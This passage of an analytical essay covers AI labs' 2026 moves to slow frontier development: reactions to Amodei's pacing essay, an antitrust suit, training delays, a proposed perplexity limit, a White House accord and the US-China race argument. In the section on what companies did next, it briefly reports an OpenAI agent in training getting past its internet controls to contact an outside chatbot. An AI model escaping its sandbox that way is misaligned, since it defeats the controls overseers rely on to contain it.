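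Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He argued that researchers could not have used the time well, because they would have learned little about the dangers of powerful AI from the simple models that existed then. The argument is reasonable, but it also justifies not pausing during the years when Anthropic grew from a small laboratory into one of the leaders. Critics can fairly ask whether a pause would have helped governments, even if it would not have helped researchers.

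The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. He promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, did not commit to any particular policy. Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

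Zuckerberg disagreed with the others about the need to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* quotes his argument that the market already punishes careless companies, because nobody wants an AI agent that ignores instructions: "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to work on safety, and urged companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to self-improving AI.

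His argument works for faults that customers notice and dislike, but it doesn't cover the central externality, a model that pleases its owner while harming strangers. Meta would also give up less than Anthropic by following his advice about computing power, since Meta has billions of users to serve. Still, if all the companies followed that advice, AI would probably improve itself more slowly.

The agreement among the others created a legal problem. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to OpenAI's head of global affairs. A lawsuit followed by 21 September. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust claim that the companies had coordinated to slow down and might have harmed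 their paying subscribers. The claim is only an allegation, but it partly explains why four well-connected men don't simply agree to stop. A private deal to hold back a product can be illegal even if its purpose is safety, and Amodei had already written in his essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI had another accident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past its internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. It also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Exame, had done worse than its predecessor on safety tests. The abandoned release is the best evidence from 2026 of a company giving up sales for safety, because the model was finished and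 outsiders could see that it didn't appear. OpenAI kept selling the original Astra, which limited the loss.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that all companies would agree not to cross until they could monitor AI properly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, the limit could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would test their models on the same text, and none would train a model that scored better than the limit until researchers had reached an agreed milestone.

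OpenAI's figures show how a limit on perplexity might work. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better). Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He named no limit or date. A company could also make its model more capable in later stages of training without changing this error, so a limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Altman endorsed the idea, but no company had agreed to a number by early December.

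Hours later Alexandr Wang of Meta published the essay in which he said the whole industry would probably have to leave its default path. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. He also complained of "lazy thinking" among colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that people quickly pointed out that his own job is to build superintelligence, and that his essay named no specific changes.

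Wang replied to them the next day that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Amodei agrees that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI. Both men therefore reject the view that anyone in their posts would do the same. That belief is flattering to a leader, but it also makes it harder for either of them to blame competition if something goes wrong.

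Eight days after Wang's essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the most explicit delay so far. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. A commenter on that post adds that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could set it back more than the delay.

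WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives context for the delay. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if all its progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

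The harshest criticism is that nobody can verify the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published by Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original date or will see training begin. It accepts that something was delayed, because the company had already told investors so in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading, and the delay affected a model that nobody could yet buy.

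Anthropic's policy on using new models suggests how much competition affects its choices. The company has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. He calls the voluntary rule an experiment, so the wait may get longer, but the current difference is what one would expect if he wants to slow down and is afraid to do it alone.

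The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them at the close for an unrelated reason. This case doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish any pause.

Several of the year's measures differ in whether they depended on rivals and whether an outsider could check them:

| Measure | Depended on rivals? | What an outsider can check |
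|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | No | Only OpenAI's account |
| Meta's delay of Muse | No | The late launch, but not the reason |
| OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release | No | That the model did not appear |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | No | METR's published findings |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | The prospectus, but not the dates |
| Pachocki's common limit | Yes | Nothing yet, since there is no limit |
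| The White House accord | Joint but voluntary | Whether the companies meet the dates below |

Amodei thinks good practice spreads because companies compete for staff. When a recruit joins because of a safety measure, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the measure, and calls this a "Race to the Top". OpenAI's promise, made on the day of his essay, to match Anthropic's evaluators fits this theory. The history of pause pledges fits it less well, because companies also copied each other's exceptions. Amodei also admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

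Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the first deadlines, which officials and companies set on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then, though at SpaceX and at Meta a single founder can replace the board that the committee answers to.

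OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that most visibly delayed their newest work in 2026, were also the two in the lead, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. The companies' intentions will be easier to judge if one of them delays after falling behind.

### Whether China leaves them a choice

American companies often say that they can't slow down much because Chinese ones wouldn't. They argue that if Chinese developers took the lead, an authoritarian state would control the most powerful technology in the world, which would be worse than the danger of going fast. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Amodei accepts much of this argument. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and treats the lead as time they can spend on safety. He also wants to extend that lead by keeping advanced chips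 out of China.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that this picture is wrong, because a race has a finish line, as the one to the Moon did, and AI has no point at which one country has won for good. Weapons have usually spread from the country that invented them to others, and software spreads faster. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published a model of the same kind four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. If followers learn this much from the leader, they will also move faster when the leader does.

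How far this supports a slowdown depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Suppose Chinese companies are nine months behind and American ones stop for a year. If the Chinese companies could advance only by copying, they would catch up after nine months and then stall. If they could make the same progress unaided, they would finish the year three months ahead. The truth is probably in between, since Arbel and Tokson themselves say that o1 shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese researchers could innovate. Either way, a six-week delay would leave most of a nine-month lead intact. The China argument may rule out a long pause by one country, but it doesn't explain why a company can't spend another month or two on testing.

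The best objection to Arbel and Tokson is that if each generation of AI builds a better one, and the gains keep compounding, a lead of a few months could become permanent. They acknowledge this possibility but doubt it will happen, because progress usually meets diminishing returns and eventually runs short of chips and electricity. They wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes. But if he is right, racing also becomes more dangerous, because nobody knows how to control the resulting AI. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for the one who does it.

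Arbel and Tokson also claim that talk of a race helps to create one. When the United States announces that it must dominate AI, China sees a threat and invests more, and Americans then cite that investment as proof that they were right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. The talk also gives companies an excuse for neglecting safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the story of a race with China to argue for lighter regulation and military partnerships. It quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who tell this story believe it.

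The reaction to Amodei's September essay looked much like a security dilemma. He had asked for both cooperation with China and tighter limits on its chips. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected a slowdown. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds his account of what a Chinese lead would do "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

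The history of the American companies supports Arbel and Tokson to some extent. OpenAI's founders cited Google as their reason for starting the company in 2015, and began mentioning China in their emails two years later. Competition with China therefore can't explain why they joined the race, though it may well explain why leaving is harder now. Chinese companies have since become serious competitors, and a new chief executive would have to deal with them even if his predecessors had helped create the rivalry.
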